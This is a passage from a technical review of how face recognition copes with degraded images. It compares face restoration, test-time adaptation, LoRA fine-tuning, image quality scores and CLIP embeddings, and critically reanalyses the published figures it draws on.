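The latent code can change the person's identity, because it describes a realistic face that only resembles the input. Wang and colleagues measured the angle between the ArcFace embedding of the undamaged original and those of the degraded and restored faces. Restoration reduced the angle from 47.9° to 34.6°. When they removed the adjustment and kept only the latent code, the angle rose to 74.8°, so the restored face was further from the right person than the degraded one. Removing StyleGAN2's knowledge of faces instead raised the angle only to 35.0°. The identity therefore comes from the input, and the generator contributes mostly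 to appearance.

*Towards Robust Blind Face Restoration with Codebook Lookup Transformer* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced CodeFormer, which builds a restored face from a fixed set of learned codebook entries. It first learns 1,024 entries from sharp faces, along with a decoder that turns a 16 by 16 grid of entries into a 512 by 512 pixel image. A transformer then uses the whole degraded image to predict which entry belongs in each of the 256 grid positions. A setting w between 0 and 1 controls how much the decoder also uses features taken directly from the input.

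CodeFormer can change a face's identity by predicting the wrong codebook entries, for example those for a slightly different nose, or because its 1,024 entries cannot reproduce every face exactly. On artificially degraded celebrity photographs, the cosine similarity to the original was 0.32 for the degraded input, 0.42 for GFPGAN and 0.60 for CodeFormer. With the correct entry at every position, CodeFormer's similarity was 0.89, and the remaining error came from the codebook. The comparison with GFPGAN favours CodeFormer because the test used CodeFormer's training degradations, which shrink faces by a factor of up to 30, while GFPGAN was trained on factors of up to 8.

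*DiffBIR* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) restores an image in two stages. It first removes the degradation, then uses a diffusion model to regenerate the lost content. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the output of the first stage. Because the second stage adds details that were not in the input, the restored face can look like a different person.

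Later work confirms that face restoration does not reliably preserve identity. *FaceMe* (2025) compared eight earlier methods, including GFPGAN and CodeFormer, and found that they either left artefacts or produced clean faces that did not match the true identity. *IQPFR* (2025) warns that no method preserves identity perfectly and that a restored face can mislead anyone using it to identify the person.

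### Losses and reference photographs that protect identity

GFPGAN's training already includes a penalty for changing the person:

$$L_{\text{id}}=\lambda\,\big\lVert \eta(\hat y)-\eta(y)\big\rVert_1$$

where ŷ is the restored face, y is the original, η is a trained ArcFace network and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This loss is no guarantee. The version of GFPGAN that relied on the latent code alone was trained with it and still lost the identity. CodeFormer scored higher on identity without any such loss, although on a test that suited it. Wang and colleagues also measured identity with ArcFace, the recogniser that the loss uses, so their 34.6° may look better than it would with an unrelated recogniser.

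Another approach gives the restorer a good photograph of the same person as a reference. *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* (2025) reports that CodeFormer and DiffBIR produce good-looking images but preserve identity worse than methods that use a reference. *IConFace* (2026), another reference-based method, kept 160 (95.8%) of the 167 local traits, such as moles, that human reviewers had confirmed in both the original and at least one reference. The next-best method kept 92.2%.

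Restoring a face with features from a reference photograph works for repairing a family album but is dangerous for verification. At a border gate, the only reference is the passport photograph, and the gate must decide whether the traveller is the person in it. A restorer that borrows features from that photograph would make an impostor look more like the passport's owner. The risk is greatest on the worst images. *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* presents it as a strength that the method can produce a face close to the true one from an almost unrecognisable input, but most of the detail in such a face must come from the reference.

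### What restoration does to accuracy

Kang and colleagues applied GFPGAN, CodeFormer and DiffBIR to corrupted LFW images, without reference photographs, and measured the change in accuracy for all 19 recognisers. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Corruption | GFPGAN | CodeFormer | DiffBIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | +20.67 | +22.27 | +17.97 |
| Shot noise | +11.53 | +10.67 | +5.06 |
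| Gaussian noise | +8.92 | +8.18 | +4.03 |
| Speckle noise | +8.44 | +6.86 | +3.63 |
| Impulse noise | +6.19 | +5.45 | +4.80 |
| Frost | +1.70 | +0.90 | +1.21 |
| Fog | −0.06 | −0.69 | −7.09 |
| Random occlusion | −1.24 | −2.03 | −1.95 |
| Defocus blur | −1.34 | −2.79 | −7.61 |
| Low contrast | −1.58 | −2.24 | −10.53 |
| Mean of 20 corruptions | +2.63 | +2.25 | −0.05 |
| Mean without the five kinds of noise | −0.21 | −0.56 | −2.43 |

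The average benefit comes entirely from restoring noisy images. Salt-and-pepper noise alone accounts for about two fifths of GFPGAN's mean gain and half of CodeFormer's, and its published strength can hardly be right. A median filter might achieve much of the same gain without inventing any part of a face.

The losses on low contrast and occlusion are easier to understand. GFPGAN and CodeFormer were trained on sharp face images degraded with blur, downsampling, noise and compression, but not with occlusion or reduced contrast. If an ellipse covers one eye, a restorer may fill in an eye that may well not look like the person's own.

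Blur was part of that training, so the loss on defocus blur is more surprising. That loss is an average across encoders, and the effect differs between them. GFPGAN raises SphereFace's accuracy on defocused images by 10.15 points but lowers AdaFace's by 10.63. This fits the idea that restoration mainly helps encoders that make poor use of the original image. AdaFace can still extract some useful information from a blurred face, and GFPGAN replaces the blur with sharp details that may be wrong.

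Restoring images with GFPGAN raises SphereFace's score by 7.77 points and lowers AdaFace's by 2.05, averaged over all 20 corruptions. AdaFace gets worse on every corruption, including all five kinds of noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that restoration distorts facial landmarks, and that this outweighs the benefit for a model already robust to noise.

The published changes in accuracy cannot be averages over all five severity levels. TopoFR averages 70.70% on salt-and-pepper noise over those levels, and adding its reported gain of 30.03 points would give 100.73%. Each change also corresponds to a whole number of LFW's 6,000 pairs, as it would if Kang and colleagues had tested a single level. Adding SphereFace's gain to its five-level average would give 92.40%, but this is not a reliable figure to compare with AdaFace's 95.20% without restoration.

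That level must be 3 or 4. At levels 1 and 2, TopoFR's mean gain would again raise its accuracy above 100%. At level 5, ShuffleNet's accuracy on low-contrast images is already close to chance, and DiffBIR's reported loss of 11.77 points would lower it to below 40%. The next table adds GFPGAN's mean changes to the recognisers' mean accuracy at levels 3 and 4.

| Recogniser | Change with GFPGAN | Level 3: before and after | Level 4: before and after |
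|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | −2.05 | 98.46%, 96.41% | 95.57%, 93.52% |
| ArcFace | +0.09 | 96.73%, 96.82% | 93.44%, 93.53% |
| TopoFR | +3.52 | 94.37%, 97.89% | 88.64%, 92.16% |
| SphereFace | +7.77 | 85.01%, 92.78% | 79.11%, 86.88% |

Either way, SphereFace with restoration scores 5.7 or 8.7 points below AdaFace without it. An operator with a weak recogniser would gain more by replacing it than by adding a restorer. TopoFR at level 3 comes within 0.6 points of AdaFace, but AdaFace's published averages differ from each other by more than that, so it is unclear which model is better.

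These are balanced accuracies, so they do not show whether restoration causes false matches. Restoration models fill gaps with typical features, which might make strangers look more alike, as masks do when both people wear one. If so, a threshold set on unrestored images would accept too many impostors.

### Tests on real long-range video

OODFace's corruptions are artificial, and so are the degradations that GFPGAN and CodeFormer were trained to remove. In *Restore What Matters*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested restoration on real footage from BRIAR, a US government collection of faces filmed from long distances, raised positions and drones. Hot air along the line of sight blurs and warps many of these videos. The team used a restorer designed for this turbulence, then AdaFace to recognize the faces.

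Rank-20 accuracy is the share of searches in which the right person is among the top 20 results. The table's last column shows the share of searches for enrolled people that fail when the threshold is set so that 1% of searches for people who are not enrolled produce a false match.

| Processing | TMR at 0.1% FMR | Rank-20 accuracy | Failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 62.6% | 87.2% | 51.2% |
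| Restore every video | 63.5% | 86.5% | 51.6% |
| Restore selected videos | 63.3% | 86.9% | 49.9% |
| Restore selected videos, restorer trained with recognition loss | 64.1% | 87.4% | 49.9% |

Restoring every video improves verification slightly and makes both kinds of search slightly worse. This agrees with OODFace's finding that restoration barely helps AdaFace, even though the restorer, images and measures differ. The best version beats no restoration by 1.5, 0.2 and 1.3 points, much less than the gains of over 3% on all metrics that the paper's introduction mentions.

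The last row comes from training the restorer together with the recogniser's loss:

$$L=L_{\text{AdaFace}}+\lambda\,\big\lVert R_{\text{old}}(x)-R_{\text{new}}(x)\big\rVert_1$$

The second term keeps the new restorer's output close to that of a frozen copy of the old one. It doesn't require a clean version of x, so Guo and colleagues could train on real degraded video. Without this term, the restorer largely lost its ability to restore images. Its PSNR, a measure of how closely an image matches the original, fell from 31.9 to 15.7 decibels, and failed searches rose from 51.6% to 52.5%. A recognition loss therefore helps only if something else keeps the restorer from changing too much.

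Fewer searches failed when the whole frame was restored before the face was aligned (49.9%) than when the face was aligned first (51.4%). Guo and colleagues explain that a tight crop deprives the restorer of context. OODFace corrupted faces that were already aligned, so its restorers presumably worked on tight crops and might do somewhat better on whole photographs.

To compare restoration with better training data, another experiment by Guo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on WebFace4M with ordinary augmentation, then added poor-quality BRIAR footage, and finally added restored copies of that footage.

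| Training data | TMR without restoration | TMR with restoration | Rank-20 without restoration | Rank-20 with restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M | 28.99% | 31.13% | 65.09% | 67.23% |
| With poor-quality footage | 32.58% | 32.83% | 73.90% | 74.53% |
| With restored copies as well | 35.22% | 35.53% | 73.21% | 73.58% |

Restoring the test videos adds 2.1 points to the true match rate of the first model but only about 0.3 to the other two. Restoration helps little once an encoder has learned from poor images. The restored copies are more useful as training material, where they raise the true match rate by 2.6 points but lower rank-20 accuracy by 0.7 points.

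### Restoring only some images

Since restoration helps with noise and hurts elsewhere, an obvious improvement is to apply it only to images that a detector judges suitable. Kang and colleagues propose choosing defences in this way but do not test it. Guo and colleagues tested it with a classifier that predicts how good each video's quality already is and whether restoration would move the right person down the search results. Their system skips restoration if the quality is high enough or the rank is likely to get worse.

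To train the second prediction, they compared each person's rank before and after restoration:

$$\text{label}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{before}}-r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}}-1\right)$$

A move from rank 10 to rank 2 gives a label of 0.82, no change gives 0.37, and a fall from rank 2 to rank 10 gives 0.007. In about 63.5% of the videos, the right person ranked first both before and after restoration, so restoration could not have improved the rank.

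Restoring only selected videos, rather than all of them, cut failed searches from 51.6% to 49.9% and saved computing time by skipping about 70% of the videos. But verification was slightly better when every video was restored, and rank-20 accuracy was best with no restoration. Guo and colleagues describe the videos behind their rank statistics both as an internal test set and as training examples for the classifier. If the two sets overlapped, the result would be too optimistic.

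Their paper gives no error rate for the classifier, but OODFace's figures allow a rough estimate of what mistakes would cost. Suppose that a share π of images is noisy. Restoration adds g points of accuracy on these and costs ℓ points on the rest. If the detector catches a share h of the noisy images and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the average change is

$$\Delta=\pi h g-(1-\pi)f\ell$$

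Averaged over the 19 recognisers, DiffBIR raises accuracy on noisy images by g = 7.1 points and lowers it on the other corruptions by ℓ = 2.4 points. A quarter of the images in OODFace are noisy, so a perfect noise detector would change DiffBIR's mean effect from −0.05 to +1.77 points. At a well-lit gate, perhaps 1% of images are noisy. With a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, DiffBIR would lower accuracy by about 0.18 points. To break even, the detector could wrongly flag at most 2.7% of the rest. GFPGAN lowers accuracy on the other corruptions by only 0.2 points, so with the same detector it would raise accuracy at the gate by about 0.08 points, which hardly justifies the extra system.

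GFPGAN lowers AdaFace's accuracy on noisy images too, so a noise detector would be the wrong tool for AdaFace. Nor can the detector rely on visual quality alone. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that how good a face looks often differs from how useful it is to a recogniser, because modern recognisers tolerate many distortions. Guo and colleagues' classifier avoids this problem by learning from the recogniser's own results, but an operator who changes the recogniser would have to retrain the classifier.

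## Adapting the deployed model or rejecting the image

Filters and restorers change the image but not the encoder. An operator with access to the encoder can instead adjust it to the incoming images without labels, which is called test-time adaptation. The simplest methods change only the normalisation layers, because these store statistics of the training images that no longer fit when the incoming images differ.

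### Why stored statistics mislead the network

Batch normalisation keeps each feature inside the network on a standard scale, so that later layers receive values in the range they learned to handle:

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here z is the value of a feature, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network learns the scale γ and the shift β, and calculates μ and σ² from each batch of images. After training, it uses fixed averages of μ and σ², so that a person's embedding doesn't depend on who else is in the batch.

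Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and takes the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 on four clean faces. Leaving γ and β aside, normalisation turns these into −1, −1, 1 and 1. Fog then changes the values to 7, 7, 9 and 9. With the stored statistics they become 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, so a later layer that used the sign to tell the faces apart now gets a positive number for all of them. Normalising the foggy values with their own mean of 8 and standard deviation of 1 gives −1, −1, 1 and 1 again.

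Real estimates from four images would be unreliable. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix the stored statistics (s) with those of the n incoming images (t):

$$w=\frac{n}{n+N},\qquad \bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

The weight w of the incoming images grows with their number, while a larger N gives the stored values more weight. With N = 16 and only four foggy faces, the mean rises from 4 to 4.8, and the normalised values are still 1.2 and 2.3. With 64 foggy faces, the mean rises to 7.2, and the normalised values are −0.2 and 1.4.

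Schneider and colleagues tested this on photographs of objects. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight, and to 50.7% when the network could use all 50,000 images with the same corruption. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reached a similar conclusion independently.

### The Korean senior face benchmark

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried test-time adaptation on faces in *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services*. They collected 700 photographs of 70 Korean celebrities, ten of each, because the usual test sets contain few elderly East Asian people. Most were in their 60s, 70s or 80s when photographed, and 36 of the 70 are women. The team formed 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs from these photographs. Only 3,150 genuine pairs are possible, so the test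 reuses each photograph many times and provides much less independent evidence than 6,000 independent pairs would. Copyright prevents the team from releasing the images.

The smaller and larger versions of ArcFace, AdaFace and TopoFR all scored between 99.0% and 99.2% on the clean pairs. Seo and colleagues then applied ten of OODFace's corruptions and adapted the larger TopoFR model using batches of 16, 32 or 48 images. The baseline was the same model without adaptation.

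Their method comes from *Tent* (2020), which re-estimates the statistics and also adjusts γ and β to make a classifier's predictions more confident. A deployed face encoder has no classifier, so Seo and colleagues treat the embedding itself as a list of scores and minimise its entropy:

$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log p_{ij},\qquad p_i=\text{softmax}(h(x_i))$$

B is the batch size, h(x_i) is the embedding of image i, and j indexes its entries. The loss is lower when a few large entries dominate the embedding, a property with no obvious connection to identity. The paper describes the method as leaving the model's weights unchanged, but γ and β are also learned weights.

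The table shows the results with a batch size of 48 and one adjustment per batch, which was the best setting overall. The last three columns give the change in percentage points.

| Corruption | Level 5, before | Level 5, after | Change at level 5 | Change at level 3 | Change at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 55.35% | 78.32% | +22.97 | +5.75 | +0.50 |
| Speckle noise | 62.57% | 79.58% | +17.02 | +6.12 | +0.08 |
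| Gaussian noise | 60.65% | 73.77% | +13.12 | +3.80 | −0.05 |
| Frost | 82.75% | 83.85% | +1.10 | +0.57 | +0.05 |
| Facial distortion | 70.17% | 71.18% | +1.02 | −0.62 | −0.58 |
| Saturation | 96.17% | 96.07% | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pixelation | 89.75% | 89.25% | −0.50 | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Defocus blur | 65.62% | 63.85% | −1.77 | −6.00 | −0.87 |
| Zoom blur | 92.38% | 90.37% | −2.02 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
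| Spatter | 84.10% | 81.88% | −2.22 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| Mean | 75.95% | 80.81% | +4.86 | +0.90 | −0.09 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 41.5%, but this is a relative figure for a rise of 22.97 points from a starting accuracy of 55.35%. At level 5, the median gain is about half a point, and accuracy falls on five of the ten corruptions. Small differences are unreliable because two of the paper's tables give different accuracies, 60.65% and 64.70%, for the same unadapted model under the strongest Gaussian noise. The large gains on low contrast and noise are real, but AdaFace's results at OODFace's lowest contrast suggest that a better encoder may not need adaptation.

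Adaptation can also lower accuracy when the images are nearly clean. On the age-gap test AgeDB-30, a smaller TopoFR model with batches of 48 lost accuracy on all ten corruptions at level 1, by 1.2 points on average. Batches of 256 reduced the drop to 0.4 points.

Adjusting the model three times per batch gave lower accuracy than adjusting it once on every corruption and level in the table. The benefit therefore probably comes more from the new means and variances than from the entropy loss, although Seo and colleagues did not test those statistics alone.

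In their measurements at the lowest contrast, the average cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.89 for genuine pairs and 0.88 for strangers, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would have let almost anyone through. After adaptation, the averages were 0.25 and 0.10, and the same gate would have rejected almost everyone. That error is safer, but the gate still wouldn't work. The accuracy figures hide this problem because the LFW protocol sets a new threshold for each test, which an operator cannot do without labelled images.

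### Where test-time adaptation breaks down

Waiting for a batch of images is easy when searching recorded video but not at a border gate, which receives one traveller at a time. Seo and colleagues tested no batch smaller than 16, but Schneider and colleagues got a benefit from a single image by giving the stored statistics a weight of N = 16. Without the stored statistics, they needed about eight images to match the unadapted network.

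The images in a batch must also share the same fault. If the four clean and four foggy faces from the earlier example are in one batch, their joint mean is 6 and their standard deviation is 2.55. The clean values become −1.6, −1.6, 0 and 0, and the foggy values become 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.2, so the new statistics suit neither group. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled corruptions and severities, adaptation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. *Covariance-aware Feature Alignment with Pre-computed Source Statistics* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Kumagai, 2022) identifies the same weakness in systems where one central model serves many cameras.

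Every comparison of a foggy camera image with a good passport photograph has this problem. The operator could process the two kinds of image separately, but would then compare embeddings from two differently adjusted networks. Seo and colleagues corrupted the whole test set, so their results don't show how well such a comparison works.

Batches with few people in them are particularly risky for face recognition. Suppose all the images are frames of one man, and a feature that distinguishes him from others always has the value 6. The batch mean is then 6, so normalisation turns the feature into 0. Real frames vary, so the loss would be less complete, but a camera following one person produces this kind of batch. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, report that adapting a model works worse on small batches, mixed corruptions and images in a correlated order. They instead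 use a diffusion model to change the images, which for faces would again risk altering the person's identity.

Finally, many networks have no batch normalisation. Vision transformers usually normalise each image separately, so they have no stored statistics to replace. Schneider and colleagues also found that the benefit of replacing these statistics disappeared for networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, which suggests that very broad training can provide the same benefit. For transformers and CLIP, *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) proposes small added modules that push the internal features of corrupted images back towards their clean values. These modules must be trained beforehand, but they need no adjustment during use.

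### Small updates from labelled images

An operator who can label some poor-quality images can adapt the encoder more directly by continuing to train it on them. Changing all the weights works badly when the new dataset is small. *PETALface* (Narayan, Nair et al., 2024) instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction. A 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix has over a million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it is the product of two thin matrices with 16,384 weights in total.

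PETALface adds two such corrections, W₁ and W₂, to the frozen matrix W₀ and mixes them according to an image quality score q:

$$x_{\text{out}}=W_0x+\alpha W_1x+(1-\alpha)W_2x,\qquad \alpha=0.5+(q-t)$$

The threshold t is one standard deviation above the average quality of the new dataset. TinyFace images have an average quality score of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An average TinyFace image gets α = 0.35 and so relies more on W₂.

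Narayan and colleagues trained a transformer with the ArcFace loss on WebFace4M, then adapted it to TinyFace with 7,804 labelled images. The IJB-C row gives the true match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Test | Original model | All weights retrained | One LoRA correction | PETALface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyFace, rank-1 | 73.31% | 71.11% | 75.64% | 75.72% |
| LFW | 99.76% | 98.31% | 99.73% | 99.66% |
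| AgeDB-30 | 97.35% | 83.45% | 96.71% | 96.45% |
| IJB-C | 96.66% | 76.10% | 95.28% | 95.27% |

Retraining all the weights made the model worse even on TinyFace. PETALface gained 2.4 points on TinyFace, nearly all of it from ordinary LoRA; the second correction and the quality score added only 0.08. On IJB-C, the share of genuine pairs rejected rose by about two fifths, from 3.3% to 4.7%, although the paper calls the loss on better images negligible.

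The gain on TinyFace is also no larger than the gain from augmentation without TinyFace labels. Adding misaligned copies to the training data gained 2.7 points for a different ArcFace network trained on the same WebFace4M images. Labelled target images helped much more on BRIAR's long-range video, where the training set is far larger. PETALface raised the true match rate there from 45.9% to 55.4% at a false match rate of 0.1%. The same adapted model gave mixed results on IJB-S, which it had not been trained on. Rank-1 accuracy rose from 22.5% to 38.3% when matching surveillance frames to each other, but fell from 46.2% to 43.6% when matching them to good photographs taken from several angles.

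Two papers from 2026 try to avoid the loss on good images. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver and Riggan, 2026) multiplies the correction by a factor that depends on image quality, so a sharp photograph passes through nearly the original network. It reports gains on both surveillance and standard test sets. *FaceMoE* sends each part of the face to two of three subnetworks, so that training on poor images can change some subnetworks while others keep what they learned before. Both methods need labelled poor images, and Dilaver and Riggan's also needs a quality score that works on whatever images the camera produces.

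### Scores that predict a recognition failure

If neither the image nor the model can be improved, the system can refuse to decide. That requires a score for how useful an image is to the recogniser, and three well-known methods derive one from face embeddings. SER-FIQ runs the image through the network many times, each time with a different random part switched off, and gives a high score if the embeddings agree. CR-FIQA learns to predict how close an image's embedding lies to its own person's weight vector, relative to the nearest other person's. Probabilistic face embeddings attach a variance to every entry of the embedding and compare two faces by

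$$s=-\frac12\sum_{l}\left[\frac{(\mu_l-\mu'_l)^2}{\sigma_l^2+\sigma_l'^2}+\ln(\sigma_l^2+\sigma_l'^2)\right]$$

where μ_l and μ'_l are the two faces' values for entry l, and σ_l² and σ'_l² are their variances. If the values differ by 0.2, the fraction is 4 when the variances add up to 0.01 but only 1 when they add up to 0.04. A difference in an uncertain entry therefore counts for less. The logarithm lowers the score of uncertain pairs, and a system can also reject any image whose variances are too large.

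Researchers judge such scores with an error-versus-discard curve, also called an error-versus-reject curve. The survey *Face Image Quality Assessment* (2020) describes the procedure, in which the evaluator fixes the match threshold, gives each pair a quality value based on its two images, and discards the worst pairs step by step. The curve shows the error rate among the remaining pairs, usually the share of genuine pairs that the matcher rejects. A steep fall means the score finds the images that cause errors, while a flat curve means it does no better than discarding at random. *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* (2023) warns that the error can rise sharply when almost everything has been discarded, and its examples compare methods at discard rates up to 20%.

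The curve leaves out the consequences of refusing people. Suppose 10,000 genuine travellers use a gate and 1,000 of their images are poor. The recogniser wrongly rejects 1% of the good images and 40% of the poor ones. A realistic quality check catches 80% of the poor images but also refuses 10% of the good ones.

| Quality check | Refused by the check | Wrongly rejected by the recogniser | Error among compared images | Travellers who pass |
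|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 490 | 4.9% | 9,510 |
| Perfect | 1,000 | 90 | 1.0% | 8,910 |
| Realistic | 1,700 | 161 | 1.9% | 8,139 |
| Random | 1,700 | 407 | 4.9% | 7,893 |

The realistic check cuts the error rate by more than half, but it also stops 1,371 travellers who would have passed, about four for every wrong rejection it prevents. The check helps honest travellers only if the gate can then take a better photograph, which it could also do after an ordinary rejection. Security is the stronger reason for a quality check. In Seo and colleagues' low-contrast test, the unadapted encoder could barely tell strangers apart, and refusing such images would have kept impostors out. An evaluation should therefore plot false matches as well.

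### Quality scores on unfamiliar corruptions

A good error-versus-discard curve shows only that a quality score ranks images correctly. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) points out that a system in operation rejects images below a fixed quality threshold, not a fixed share of them. Even if a score ranks foggy faces perfectly, a threshold chosen using clear-weather images could lead the system to reject nearly all of them, or none.

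The ranking can also fail on faults that the score doesn't measure. *Predicting Face Recognition Performance Using Image Quality* (2015) predicted errors from pose and lighting. For two commercial recognisers, removing the worst-ranked images reduced the error sharply at first, but the error then levelled off, which the paper attributes to other kinds of degradation. Learned scores cover more faults but depend on their training images. On TinyFace, Narayan and colleagues got 75.34% accuracy when they used CR-FIQA to control the mix of corrections and 75.64% when they used a general image quality score. They suspect that CR-FIQA's training photographs lacked the right degradations, but such a small gap is weak evidence.

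Quality scores can also disagree about the same images. AdaFace relies on embedding length, and its paper reports a correlation of 0.52 between that length and one automatic quality score. Dilaver and Riggan measured a correlation of only 0.10 between embedding length and the quality score SER-FIQ on 1,000 training images. They add that length is especially uninformative when all the images are poor, which is when an operator most needs the score.

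Schneider and colleagues came closest to testing an unfamiliar corruption, again with photographs of objects. They estimated a network's accuracy from how far its internal statistics had moved from their stored values. The estimate was off by 1 to 2 percentage points when they calibrated it on the same corruption, but by 5 to 15 when they used a different corruption from the same category. An operator could use this measure to raise an alarm about a whole camera, but it gives little information about a single traveller.

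SER-FIQ may have a further weakness at very low contrast. It treats stable embeddings as a sign of quality, but Seo and colleagues' unadapted encoder gave nearly the same embedding to everyone. If that embedding also stays the same when parts of the network are switched off, SER-FIQ would give high scores to images that the recogniser cannot tell apart. Nobody appears to have tested this, which could be done by running SER-FIQ on OODFace's low-contrast images with the rejection threshold set on clean ones.

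## Vision-language encoders as feature extractors

In Schneider and colleagues' tests, networks trained on billions of varied images gained nothing from new normalisation statistics. This suggests that an operator with a fragile face encoder could also replace it with a network trained on a much wider range of images. The best-known candidate is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, compared with at most about 12 million photographs for the AdaFace models discussed earlier.

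### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings have the same number of entries. In each training step, the program takes a batch of N images with their captions and adjusts both encoders to lower the loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_j)}+\log\frac{\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s\,u_j\cdot v_i)}\right]$$

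Here u_i is the embedding of image i and v_i that of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so their dot product is the cosine similarity. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The factor s multiplies the cosines, as in ArcFace, but CLIP learns its value.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the only other caption in the batch. With s = 100, the scores are 30 and 28, so the right caption gets a probability of 0.88 and the image adds 0.13 to the first part of the sum. Training raises the first similarity and lowers the second. The loss is the same as a face encoder's softmax loss, except that it has no margin and uses a caption's embedding in place of a person's weight vector.

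A developer can compare faces with CLIP by discarding the text encoder, running both photographs through the image encoder and calculating the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. CLIP's loss never compares two images directly, so training does not explicitly require photographs of the same person to have similar embeddings.

### Why captions only partly identify people

Most captions describe a scene without naming the people in it. If a batch contains photographs of two different men, both captioned "businessman in a grey suit", the captions have identical embeddings. Training therefore pulls both image embeddings towards the same point, and telling the men apart does not reduce the loss.

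A caption that names a president works more like an identity label, because training moves the embeddings of his photographs closer to those of similar text. But the network can also match a photograph to that caption using the flag behind him instead of his face. Captions therefore provide some identity supervision for famous people and very little for everyone else.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard et al., 2025) shows that embeddings that describe a person accurately can still identify them poorly. On faces from AgeDB, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of a large CLIP model predicted gender with 99.93% accuracy. At a false match rate of 1%, the same embeddings matched only 21.03% of AgeDB photo pairs showing the same person 30 years apart.

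Broad attributes such as gender and ethnicity narrow a search only slightly. The gender-labelled part of AgeDB is 54% male, and the largest of four ethnic groups in the benchmark's other dataset makes up 76% of the people. In a gallery of a million people with these proportions, knowing both attributes would still leave about 300,000 candidates on average, assuming gender and ethnicity are independent.

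### Familiar corruptions and new ones

CLIP may be robust because its training images already contain many of the faults that cause face encoders to make errors. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the corruptions in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's standard test. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a web-trained model's data included similar corruptions.

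Li and colleagues built a test from six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. They applied each at five strengths to photographs of objects in 16 categories, so random guessing scores about 6%. The next table shows the accuracy of a network trained first with CLIP's method on LAION images and then on ImageNet labels. The last column shows its accuracy after further training on about 336,000 images with the same distortions.

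| Distortion | Before | After training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted images | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Brightness changed in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Horizontal strips and colours shifted | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Image redrawn as bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers cut from other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

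The network averages 57% on the distorted images before the extra training, so it copes with some new distortions. The best models in the study matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of them. But the network's average rises to 88% after it trains on the distortions. The images therefore contained enough information for about 30 more points of accuracy, which the network could not use without the extra training, although Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network relies partly on cues a person would not use.

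Most of OODFace's corruptions are also common on the web. If CLIP did well on them, the result would show that familiarity helps, but not that CLIP can handle a fault nobody foresaw.

Training on blurred images also does not necessarily help an encoder recognise blurred faces. A blurred web photograph captioned "fans at a concert" trains the encoder to recognise a concert despite the blur, but not to recognise any of the fans unless the caption names them.

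### The source of CLIP's robustness

Captions might make a network robust through the text itself, or only by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network to match the photographs with this text and another to predict the usual class labels from the same photographs.

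A more accurate network usually also does better on unfamiliar images, so they compared networks by effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{2}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{1}(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard ImageNet test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar test. The function β gives the accuracy that an ordinary ImageNet network with the same acc₁ would have on the unfamiliar test. For example, most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points on a newly collected version of the test, while CLIP models lose about 6. At 75% on the original test, an ordinary network would score 63% on the new one and a CLIP model 69%, so CLIP's effective robustness would be 6 points.

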